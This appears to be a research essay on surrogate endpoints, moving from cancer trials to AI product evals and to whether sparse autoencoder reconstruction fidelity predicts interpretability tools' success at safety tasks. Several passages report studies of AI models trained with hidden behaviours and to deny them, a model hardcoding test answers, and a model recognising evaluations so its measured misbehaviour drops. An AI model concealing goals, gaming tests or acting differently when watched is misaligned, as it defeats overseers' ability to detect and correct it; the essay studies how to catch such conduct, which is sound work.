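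A surrogate can predict which patients do better without predicting which treatments work better. Some breast cancer patients have a complete response, meaning that drug treatment before surgery leaves no detectable cancer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes 12 trials with 11,955 patients, in which those with a complete response had relapses, similar events or deaths at 0.44 times the rate of the others. Yet R²_trial was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so drugs that produced more complete responses did not predictably delay relapse or death. Defenders of this surrogate objected that 12 trials were few and compared very different treatments. That is a reason to doubt the exact R²_trial, but the association between patients still isn't evidence about treatments.

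Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, did much better as a surrogate for overall survival in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer. The individual-level correlation was 0.90 and R²_trial was 0.85, after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. Some of this association arises because deaths count towards both measures. The surrogate still saves a lot of time, because it took about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

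One reason for the gap between the two levels is confounding, because disease severity affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Another is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs to patients without a complete response, those patients may catch up, and the trial-level association can vanish even for a surrogate that causes the outcome. A low R²_trial is therefore a good reason not to rely on a surrogate, but it doesn't prove that the surrogate is causally irrelevant.

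The approach also needs more trials than most fields have. Molenberghs and colleagues applied it to five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone. Five points are too few for a reliable regression, so they also treated each investigator's patients as a separate small trial, which gave them 176 units. R²_trial was consistently higher with the five trials than with the 176 investigators, so the estimate depended on which unit they used, and there was no statistical basis for choosing between them.

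A more direct check is to test the surrogate's predictions. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* (Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) hides one trial's result on the true endpoint, predicts it from the surrogate and the other trials, and checks whether the real result falls inside the predicted interval. It repeats this for every trial. Very wide intervals would pass easily, so their width matters as much as the number of successes.

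### Thresholds

Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, report two objections that Mitchell Gail and colleagues raised to using R²_trial to validate surrogates. First, perfect prediction requires an R²_trial of 1, which never happens in practice, and no lower value is an obvious cutoff. Second, if R²_trial is below 1, some uncertainty about a new drug's effect on the true endpoint remains however many patients enrol in the new trial. A trial that measures the true endpoint directly can reduce its error as far as its budget allows.

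Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse responded in 2006 with the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true endpoint. When positive effects are beneficial, it is the value α₀ at which the lower end of the prediction interval reaches zero:

E(β | α₀) − 1.96 √Var(β | α₀) = 0

Suppose past trials predict half a month of extra survival per point on a marker, with a standard deviation of 2 months around the prediction. Then 0.5α₀ = 1.96 × 2, so the threshold α₀ is 7.84 points. A drug that raises the marker by 6 points has a predicted benefit of 3 months, but the 95% prediction interval includes zero. The threshold is more useful to a doctor than an R² because it is in the marker's units.

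Some agencies that assess new treatments for health services have rules about surrogates. According to Weir and Taylor, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) is the only one that sets numerical limits on the correlation. It applies them to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

| Correlation R, lower end of interval | Equivalent R² | IQWiG's rating |
|---|---|---|
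| 0.85 or more | 0.72 or more | High reliability |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | Between 0.49 and 0.72 | Medium reliability |
| 0.7 or less | 0.49 or less | Not a valid surrogate |

These cut-offs are strict. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer, one of the better surrogates in cancer medicine, has an R²_trial of 0.85 but a lower limit of 0.67, so it would rate only as medium. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) sets no cut-off but asks for evidence from more than one trial and an explicit account of the uncertainty. In one survey, only 29 of 73 assessment agencies had any guidance on surrogates.

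Drug regulators have been more lenient. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug approvals that rested on surrogates. The reviewers found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the approvals, and a correlation consistently at or above 0.85 for only 5%. Agencies that pay for drugs also need to know how large the benefit is, and surrogates tend to overstate it. In a comparison of 185 trials, those that used surrogates reported effects 28% to 48% larger than those that used outcomes patients care about.

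### The surrogate paradox

The toxic drug improved the surrogate but shortened lives because of a side effect. The same paradox can arise with no side effects at all, as in this invented trial, where survival depends only on the marker:

| Marker reading | Survival | Untreated patients | Treated patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 10 years | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 years | 0 | 50 |

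Within each group, patients with higher readings live longer. The drug doubles the average reading from 0.5 to 1 but cuts average survival from 6 years to 5, because it does nothing for the sickest patients and raises the others' readings past the best level.

All four of Prentice's conditions hold here. The drug changes both the marker and survival, the marker predicts survival, and patients with the same marker reading live equally long whatever they took. But Prentice's definition concerns only whether there is an effect, not its direction. Causal sufficiency also ignores direction, since it requires only that the two risks differ.

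A high trial-level association doesn't exclude the paradox either. Suppose β_i = α_i − 5 in every past trial. R²_trial is then 1, but any drug that improves the surrogate by less than 5 points does harm, so it helps to look at the whole fitted line. In a Bayesian model by Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes, which Weir and Taylor describe, β_i is normally distributed around a + bα_i with variance τ². A perfect surrogate requires a = 0, τ² = 0 and a nonzero slope b.

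MacCormick and colleagues recount three questions that Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the danger. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might confounding explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? It is reassuring if the answer to all three is "probably not", but the answers rest on background knowledge of the disease and the drug.

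### Testing changes to AI products

Software companies face a similar problem when they change a product built on a language model. They can run an "eval", an automated test of the model's outputs, within hours. Measuring how the change affects users requires an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and takes much longer. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to the choice between the two tests. It treats each change, such as a new prompt or a different model, as a clinical trial with an effect on the eval score (α) and an effect on users (β). The eval is useful for release decisions only if α predicts β across changes of the same kind.

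Companies usually validate an eval by checking that its scores agree with human judgments of individual outputs. Schultzberg argues that this is the wrong evidence, and uses two constructed cases to prove that even Prentice's condition wouldn't be enough.

In one example, the eval effect α of each change is either 1 or 2. Within each test, a user's outcome is the score multiplied by b, plus noise, where b = c/α and c is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome depends on the product version only through the score, so Prentice's independence condition holds exactly in every test. But the effect on users is b × α = c, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the eval effect was.

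The reverse can also happen, so neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. If each change raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but independent noise affects the two measurements, the effect on the eval exactly matches the effect on users. Prentice's condition still fails because a single noisy score isn't enough to determine what the change did, so knowing which version the user had still helps predict the outcome.

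The proof shows only that this is possible, not how often it happens. The first case is rather contrived because the link between score and outcome has to change sign from one product change to the next. The breast cancer trials are better evidence that results at the two levels differ in practice.

Schultzberg also shows how noise hides a good surrogate. Nobody observes the true effects, only estimates from a limited number of eval tasks and users. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the squared correlation in a large record of past changes approaches

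observed R² = κ_S × κ_T × true R²

where each κ is a reliability, the variance of the true effects divided by that variance plus the noise variance. In the paper's worked example, a customer-support agent, eval effects have a variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, so κ_S is 4/5 = 0.8. The effects on users have a variance of 0.09 and an equal noise variance, so κ_T is 0.5. With a true R² of 0.6, a team would observe

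0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might wrongly discard the eval. The remedy is to subtract the known noise variances before computing the correlation. In simulations with 200 past changes this removed most of the bias. It can go badly wrong if the same data produce both estimates, since their errors are then correlated. With an error correlation of 0.3, the corrected figure averaged 0.86 when the truth was 0.6.

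Running more tasks makes an eval's estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. If a language model judges the outputs and is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only rescale the measured effect. But in Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points less likely to recognise good outputs from the new version makes a real improvement of 2 points look like a decline of 0.25 points.

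The decision rule has three outcomes. For an observed eval change x and an acceptable risk such as 10%, the team should

- ship the change if P(β ≤ 0 | x) is at most 10%;
- kill it if P(β > 0 | x) is at most 10%;
- run an A/B test otherwise.

If the true effects follow a normal distribution, the rule reduces to two cut-offs, and the upper one is a surrogate threshold effect. For the support agent, the team ships changes that improve the eval by at least 2.94 points and drops those that worsen it by at least 3.02 points. It ships 14% of changes and drops 6% this way. The other 80% still need an A/B test, even though the true R² is 0.6, which many researchers would consider high.

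Once a team uses the rule to ship changes on the eval alone, it stops learning how those changes affect users. If developers start making changes that raise the score without helping anyone, the remaining A/B tests may look normal, because most of the damage is among high-scoring changes that nobody tests. Schultzberg simulated such a shift. The share of shipped changes that did harm or nothing rose to 31%, though the rule was supposed to keep it at or below 10%, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. The solution is to audit a random sample of the changes the team would otherwise ship untested. When 40% of these changes were audited, the same kind of monitoring detected the shift in 96% of runs.

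Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the noise-corrected R² was only 0.023. The reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, so noise can't explain the weak result. The cut-off for shipping was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100, and the rule sent every change to an A/B test.

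This example is weak evidence against evals in general, because a clear headline isn't necessarily a clickable one, and an eval designed to predict clicks might have done better. It does show that measuring two endpoints precisely doesn't make one a surrogate for the other.

### From one class of treatment to another

Every trial-level criterion assumes that the next treatment resembles the past ones. Margueritte and colleagues write part of this assumption as

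P_new(T | X, S) = P_old(T | X, S)

where X stands for the patients' characteristics before treatment. Among similar patients, a given surrogate reading has to mean the same thing in the new trial as it did in the old data.

Progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, shows how this can fail. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten trials run when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only available second treatment gave an R²_trial of 0.98 for overall survival (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00), which would earn IQWiG's top rating. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68), which would fail. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* uses this comparison to illustrate how further active treatments, given after the cancer has grown, can weaken a surrogate. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* describes another possible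 cause, which is that the relationship between surrogate and survival may differ between classes of drug. The strong early result came from modern chemotherapy alone, while a later, weaker one also included targeted drugs, some of which work only in patients without certain mutations.

Adding more kinds of treatment to the analysis can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change in which the effect on the eval does not predict the effect on users, so R²_trial is zero in each. One class has higher average effects on both the eval and users, and pooling the two gives an R² of 0.81. That figure reflects the difference between the classes, so it doesn't help a team choose between two changes of the same class. Teams therefore have to define their classes before they look at the correlation.

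Analyzing each class separately leaves few trials per class. A compromise is to estimate the relationship for each treatment while sharing information across treatments. *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* does this for Alzheimer's drugs that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and advises readers to focus more on the uncertainty around each drug's estimate than on the central estimate.

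The strictest evidence standard that Weir and Taylor describe requires trials in the same disease, at the same stage of treatment, with the same class of drug and the same comparison. A surrogate whose evidence comes from a different class of drug may not qualify for the top level, even if that evidence is strong. This is a problem for developers of drugs with new mechanisms, because no trials of their class exist yet.

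## What usefulness means and what a validated fidelity metric would have to show

The trial-level approach carries over to interpretability with little change. The treatment is a change to a tool, such as a new SAE design, more training or a wider dictionary. The surrogate is reconstruction fidelity, and the true endpoint is success at a safety task. For change i,

α_i = fidelity of the new version − fidelity of the old version
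β_i = task success with the new version − task success with the old version

Fidelity is a good surrogate for that task if α_i predicts β_i across many changes, including changes not used to fit the relationship.

### Which comparisons count

| Comparison | What it can show | Trial-level evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that one SAE copies well and badly | Which individual results to trust | No |
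| SAEs on different language models | Mostly how the models differ | No |
| An SAE and a linear probe | Whether the SAE beats a baseline | No, since a probe has no fidelity score |
| Checkpoints from one training run | What more training does in that run | One trial, however many checkpoints |
| Two designs with the same model, layer, data and L0 | α and β for one change | Yes, one trial |

A safety team may find that a detector makes most of its mistakes on text that the SAE reconstructs badly. This association across individual texts doesn't imply that the detector would make fewer mistakes with an SAE that has a lower average reconstruction error.

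Schultzberg treats comparisons across language models, for which published scores are plentiful, as the extreme case of pooling unlike classes. The models differ so much in capability that a correlation among them is a poor guide to a small change in one of them. Repeating the same design change at several layers or on several models is more useful because it shows whether β/α is stable for that change, though not whether the next design will have the same ratio.

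A researcher can pass the same activation through the old SAE and the new one and observe both outcomes. This is an advantage over medicine, where a doctor can't do the same with a patient.

### Detection, steering and auditing

In a detection task, the tool has to pick out text with some property, such as harmful intent. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Squared error doesn't directly measure whether a property can still be predicted from the reconstruction (*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026), so researchers have to test this separately.

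The harder version of the task uses test data unlike the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested detectors on chatbot requests, including jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. They also tested the detectors on harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

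Steering needs two scores, because an intervention can change the intended behaviour but also damage others. RAVEL, a test in SAEBench, measures whether an intervention can make a model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Karvonen and colleagues average a score for changing the intended fact with a score for leaving other facts alone. An intervention that did nothing would get about half the maximum average, so it helps to look at the two scores separately. Their unlearning test similarly rewards lower accuracy on hazardous biology questions and higher accuracy on general ones.

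In an audit, an investigator must find what is wrong with a model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing this. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and most were trained not to admit it. An AI agent questions the model and submits ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. A tool's score is the success rate of an agent that can use the tool as well as chat with the model. An agent that could only chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

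These runs are expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using a cheaper check of whether a tool's output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. This check often failed to predict whether the agent would find the behaviour. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A gain in fidelity could therefore produce better clues and still leave β at zero.

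### Benchmarks and harm prevented

In AI safety, the counterpart to longer or healthier lives would be harm prevented by using the tool. Benchmark scores are only a surrogate for that outcome, and fidelity is a surrogate for benchmark scores.

Correlation is not necessarily transitive. If fidelity correlates at 0.7 with benchmark scores, and benchmark scores correlate at 0.7 with harm prevented, fidelity and harm prevented may still be uncorrelated.

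A detector can also do well on a benchmark and be nearly useless in deployment, because AUROC ignores how rare harmful prompts are. Suppose 100 prompts in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 95 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Its AUROC could exceed 0.99, but reviewers would have to check about 10,000 false alarms to find the 95. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives another example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception.

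Audits have a similar problem, because the hidden behaviours are artificial. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly to have such a behaviour may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. The tools' effect also depended on how they trained the models. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with mild training against confessing, interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models better resembles a dangerous one. Researchers can already test whether fidelity predicts benchmark results, but they still rely mostly on judgment to decide whether benchmark results predict how much harm a tool prevents.

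### Beating other tools and beating a baseline

People who call a tool useful may mean that it is better than other tools of its kind, or that it beats the best simple method. Fidelity could predict the first and be irrelevant to the second. Suppose three SAEs serve as detectors, each using a handful of latents, and a linear probe does the same job:

| Tool | Variance explained | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
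| SAE A | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| SAE B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| SAE C | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe | n/a | 0.99 |

Every gain of 0.1 in variance explained brings a gain of 0.05 in AUROC, so fidelity perfectly predicts the differences between these SAEs. A developer deciding which design to improve could rely on fidelity. A safety team that needs a detector should use the probe instead of any of the three SAEs. Even if the trend continued to perfect reconstruction, the AUROC would reach only 0.95.

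Conversely, if all three SAEs scored 0.99 and the probe 0.90, any of the SAEs would be worth using, but fidelity would not help in choosing between them.

Smith and colleagues found that further training on chat data made their SAEs better at detecting harmful intent, but closed only about half the gap to linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately kept several tasks in SAEBench even though baselines beat SAEs on them. That is reasonable in a benchmark for ranking SAEs, but a high rank on those tasks isn't a reason to use an SAE instead of a baseline.

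Medical researchers make the same choice when they compare a new drug with either a placebo or the best existing treatment. Everyone in ILLUMINATE received atorvastatin, so the trial measured what torcetrapib added. AuditBench is similar because an agent with an extra tool can still chat with the model. But a tool can improve on chat alone and still do worse than a simpler method, and the three best tools in AuditBench only prompted the model in varied ways, without examining its internals.

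The right baseline also depends on what the user already knows. Someone looking for a problem that nobody has thought of has no labelled examples to train a probe on, so the fair comparison is with prompting or with reading the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are valuable for such open-ended discovery, but that a researcher with a clear target is better off building a dataset.

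### Why the relationship is hard to measure

Sparsity is the most obvious confounder. Karvonen and colleagues found that raising L0 improves both fidelity and RAVEL scores. Lowering it often makes latents easier for people to interpret. An analysis that mixed SAEs with different L0 could therefore find that fidelity predicts good steering and poor interpretability, even if fidelity affected neither. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, on task scores as well as fidelity.

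The more than 200 SAEs in SAEBench also come from only seven designs, trained at various widths and sparsities. With only seven independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and one unusual design can create or remove it. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns concepts at several levels of generality, is such a design and often behaved unlike the other six.

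Most new designs are small modifications of old ones, so there is little variation in quality for a metric to correlate with. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether SAEBench's scores rank SAEs in the same order. The rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four deliberately different SAEs, but 0.08 for four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels. Fidelity could appear uninformative in a group of such similar SAEs and still be informative about larger changes.

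The outcomes are also noisy, which could hide a real link between fidelity and usefulness. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants from three random starting points. On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant scored best from each starting point. AuditBench uses 16 runs for each tool on each model, so if the true success rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error for one model is about 25 percentage points either way.

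MSE was far steadier than any of the task scores in Chanin's tests, which helps explain why developers like it, but a steady metric can still fail to measure usefulness.

A convincing validation would need to compare perhaps a dozen or more independent designs at matched L0, with several training runs of each and repeated scoring of the outcomes. The fidelity metric would then have to predict the results for designs left out of the analysis, separately for detection, steering and auditing. The validation should also yield a surrogate threshold effect, here the smallest fall in FVU that reliably predicts better performance. To support a claim that a tool is worth using at all, the metric would have to predict when the tool outperforms the best baseline.

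### Tasks first or understanding first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that measuring progress by the sparsity–fidelity frontier was a tactical error. It could reduce reconstruction error, but had no way to work out how low the error needed to be or what an SAE with a given error could do. The team now wants researchers to pick a measurable task connected to a safety goal and try simple methods on it first.

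The best argument for testing interpretability tools on tasks is that researchers can find out when they are wrong. The team had expected detectors built from a few SAE latents to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. The detectors mostly didn't, and work on reconstruction error would not have revealed this.

Useful results also don't require full understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The team acknowledges a possible confounder, that the direction itself contained something related to misalignment, but doubts it.

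The team sees no clear safety goal that reconstruction error tracks, so it doesn't consider reducing that error a good proxy task. It would judge even attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their results on tasks.

Leo Gao, whose team at OpenAI trained the SAE on GPT-4, defends the older aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, instead of print statements, which reveal a few facts at a time. A fuller understanding matters most when a model's outward behaviour fits several explanations, as it does when a model is scheming. Future systems may also differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

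Gao still wants to measure interpretability techniques. One test he proposes is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, simulate the activations from the explanations alone, and put the simulated activations into the model. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. This is much stricter than loss recovered, which uses the SAE's own activations and doesn't require anyone to explain them. NLAs come closer to meeting this standard, though their text could still carry information in a form that human readers wouldn't understand. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones for now.

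If the goal is full understanding, a strict form of fidelity is part of that goal rather than a proxy for it, so it doesn't have to predict success at today's tasks. It is harder to say what partial progress is worth. One reader replied to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model. Even a confident answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. An SAE that explains 95% of the variance can't rule it out, because any scheming could be in the remaining 5%.

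Critics of the pragmatic approach have a fair point about what it selects for. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter argues that nobody could have predicted how useful Newton's or Darwin's work would be. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods need extra resources but must still outperform black-box methods that don't need them, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda's team replies that a task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal hidden in a model.

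Gao's argument is a good reason to keep working on reconstruction even if better reconstruction doesn't help with current tasks. But a monitor has to work on the models people are using now, so the argument doesn't justify choosing a monitoring tool by its FVU.

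## What a low reconstruction error does and does not guarantee

A small enough reconstruction error mathematically guarantees that anything a linear probe could detect in the original activation is still detectable in the reconstruction. But most real tools have errors far larger than this guarantee allows, and the usual scores are averages that can hide the loss of a rare or faint signal.

### The margin bound

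Take a linear probe with the score s(x) = w·x + b, which flags a text as harmful when the score is positive. If the probe reads the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, its score changes by

s(x̂) − s(x) = w·(x̂ − x)

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|s(x̂) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x̂ − x‖

A linear probe's classification changes only if its score s(x) crosses zero, so replacing the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ cannot change the classification when |s(x)| is larger than ‖w‖ × ‖x̂ − x‖, where w is the probe's weight vector. The best argument for minimising squared error is that this bound holds for every linear probe, including probes for properties that nobody has thought of yet.

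With realistic numbers, the bound is too loose to guarantee that a probe's decision stays the same after reconstruction. If activations have a typical length of 100 after subtracting their average, and an SAE has an FVU of 0.2, the mean squared error is 0.2 × 100² = 2,000, so a typical error has a length of √2,000, or about 45. For a probe with ‖w‖ = 1 and a margin of 3, the bound then allows the score to change by up to about 45, or 15 times the margin. To guarantee the same decision, the error would have to be shorter than 3, which requires an FVU below 3²/100² = 0.0009.

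This threshold cannot be relaxed. Suppose b is zero, half the texts are harmful and score +3, and half are harmless and score −3. A reconstruction that copies everything except the component along w has an FVU of exactly 0.0009, but every text now scores zero, so the probe cannot distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

That is the worst case. If the error of length 45 pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its component along w would typically be about 45/√4,096, or 0.7, and would almost never exceed a margin of 3. A mediocre SAE may therefore do no harm to most probes, depending on where its errors point.

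The bound also applies only to a probe that reads the whole reconstruction. The probe's score, w·x̂, is a sum over all the active latents, plus a constant, so the evidence of harm may be spread over dozens of latents that each contribute a little. The bound doesn't guarantee that monitoring a single latent labelled "harmful intent" will work, even if the reconstruction is perfect.

A guarantee about the model's average predictions is easier to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive the bound

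R(model) ≤ R(copy) + ε + Δη

R(model) is the intact model's average loss on new text. R(copy) is its average loss with the SAE's reconstruction inserted, using only latents that were active in a calibration sample. ε is the average change in loss from the reconstruction, η is the share of new texts that require latents that were not active in that sample, and Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. The full version adds an allowance for sampling error.

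SAEs for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all pass the paper's test, which requires the bound to be lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. This test is easy to pass, for the same reason that loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that the certificate doesn't cover the meaning of individual latents. They found later layers of Llama-3-8B much easier to certify, partly because their errors grew less on the way to the output.

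### Equal errors, different losses

Even when two tools have the same error, they can lose different information. Imagine activations with only two coordinates. One is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and the other is +1 for French and −1 for English. All four combinations are equally common. One SAE copies only the harm coordinate and another copies only the language coordinate:

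| Reconstruction | MSE | FVU | Accuracy at detecting harm | Accuracy at detecting French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (harm, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| (0, language) | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |

The fidelity scores are identical, but only one of these SAEs is any use to a safety team.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves a general version, in which the user may train a new probe on the reconstruction instead of reusing the old one. Let K_X y be the predictions, for a set of labels y, of the best linear probe fitted to the activations X with a penalty λ on large weights. The distortion for those labels is

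‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

For any positive λ, there are two reconstructions with the same squared error, L0 and average distortion, where each outperforms the other on some set of labels.

The proof needs only two tokens, with activations such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction stretches the first activation to (1.5, 0), and the other stretches the second to (0, 1.5). Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 0.5, each has a distortion of 0.037 for labels that single out the token it stretches and zero for labels that single out the other.

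The paper also explains why squared error is a poor guide to what a probe needs. Suppose a tool may keep only a fixed number of directions. If n is the number of tokens and σ² is the total squared size of the activations along one direction, dropping that direction adds σ² to the squared error. The cost to refitted probes, averaged evenly over possible labels, is proportional to

(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²

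which never exceeds 1. With nλ = 1, dropping a direction of size 1,000 adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping one of size 10, but the costs to probes are 1.00 and 0.83. A quiet direction can be nearly as readable as a loud one. In this simplified setting both costs still rank the directions in the same order, so the best choice differs only if some labels matter more than others. Real SAEs have further freedom because they can use different latents on different tokens.

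A large reconstruction error doesn't prove that the reconstruction has lost information. If a tool applied the same rotation to every activation, its squared error could be large, but a probe refitted to the rotated activations would make the same predictions as before. The language model would probably fail on the rotated activations, because its later layers would not have been refitted.

The same paper tests how much this matters in practice by adding a penalty for probe distortion to an SAE's training loss and comparing the result with an ordinary SAE. The comparison uses one layer of GPT-2 small and three random starting points. Each SAE has 16,384 latents, about 31 of which are active on a typical token.

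| Measure | New SAE compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.06–0.31% lower |
| Distortion of refitted probes | 10.6–11.4% lower |
| Change in the model's predictions on web text | 1.0–2.6% smaller |
| Accuracy on a task about names | 0.9–2.4 percentage points lower |

The names task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The intact model gets 99.7% of these right. The two SAEs have practically the same squared error, but the new one is better on three other measures and worse on this task. The gain for refitted probes was also uneven. They did clearly better with the new SAE on 67–69% of a large set of random labellings, and clearly better with the ordinary one on 9–10%.

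These results come from one layer of a small, old model, and random labellings are not concepts that anyone would look for. A test on artificial data is more suggestive for safety work. When the training penalty gave extra weight to a chosen family of readouts, distortion for that family fell by 25% with no observed increase in squared error. A safety team might therefore be able to reduce distortion in the readouts it cares about, if it can specify them before training.

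Averaging over directions can also hide a large improvement. Massive activations create a dominant direction, which made the FVU of Delisle and Tan's SAEs look far too good. Delisle and Tan then trained SAEs on activations without that direction and added it back to the output. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this cut the error on the rest of the activation by 33.9%. But the overall variance explained was already 99.96%, so it could rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, which anyone ranking the two SAEs by that score would probably have overlooked.

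### Rare concepts

Averaging over tokens hides even more. Suppose a concept appears on 1 token in 10,000 and carries 1% of the variance on those tokens. An SAE that drops the concept completely adds

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

to its FVU. If it dropped 10,000 such concepts, and their contributions simply added up, its FVU would rise by only 0.01.

Measuring the model's behaviour doesn't help much. Suppose that losing the concept raises the loss by 1 nat on each affected token, so the probability of the correct token falls by almost two-thirds. With one token in 10,000 affected, the average loss rises by 0.0001 nats. If zeroing the activation raises the average loss by 10 nats, loss recovered falls by 0.0001/10, or 0.001 percentage points. In the comparison described earlier, removing 99% of an SAE's training data changed loss recovered by 200 times as much.

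Training also gives this concept little weight, because it minimises the same kind of average. A latent for the concept would improve the FVU by one part in a million, so an SAE with a limited dictionary does better by using that latent for something more common. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes an SAE that found 13 million features in a Claude model. They included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah infers that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and suggests that the rarest may be impossible to find without a breakthrough.

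Widening an SAE improves its coverage of a model's concepts only slowly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had features for only about 60% of them.

Olah notes that a feature's rarity makes it less important. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain most of a model's behaviour, but not for safety, where a model that sabotages its user once in 10,000 tasks is a serious problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) explicitly connects rare features to risk and proposes training small SAEs on a particular subject, where the concepts of interest are less rare.

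Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) give a real example of a gap that ordinary scores don't reveal in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on general educational web pages, then trained a second, small SAE with 1,024 latents to predict the first one's error on Russian text. At run time they add the two outputs. The second SAE adds about five active latents per token on Russian text.

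| Test text | Tool | Variance explained | Model's loss with the copy inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Original SAE | 0.719 | 2.385 |
| General | With the Russian SAE added | 0.719 | 2.385 |
| Russian | Original SAE | 0.455 | 4.716 |
| Russian | With the Russian SAE added | 0.725 | 2.060 |

On Russian text, the probability of the correct token rises about 14-fold (geometric mean). Scores on general text don't change. The improvement is much smaller, a 5% drop in loss, for a publicly available Llama-3.1-8B SAE that already handled Russian fairly well.

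The gap in the Qwen SAE was easy to find once someone tested it on Russian text. Finding a gap in how an SAE represents deception would require text on which the model behaves deceptively, and researchers have little of that outside artificial examples.

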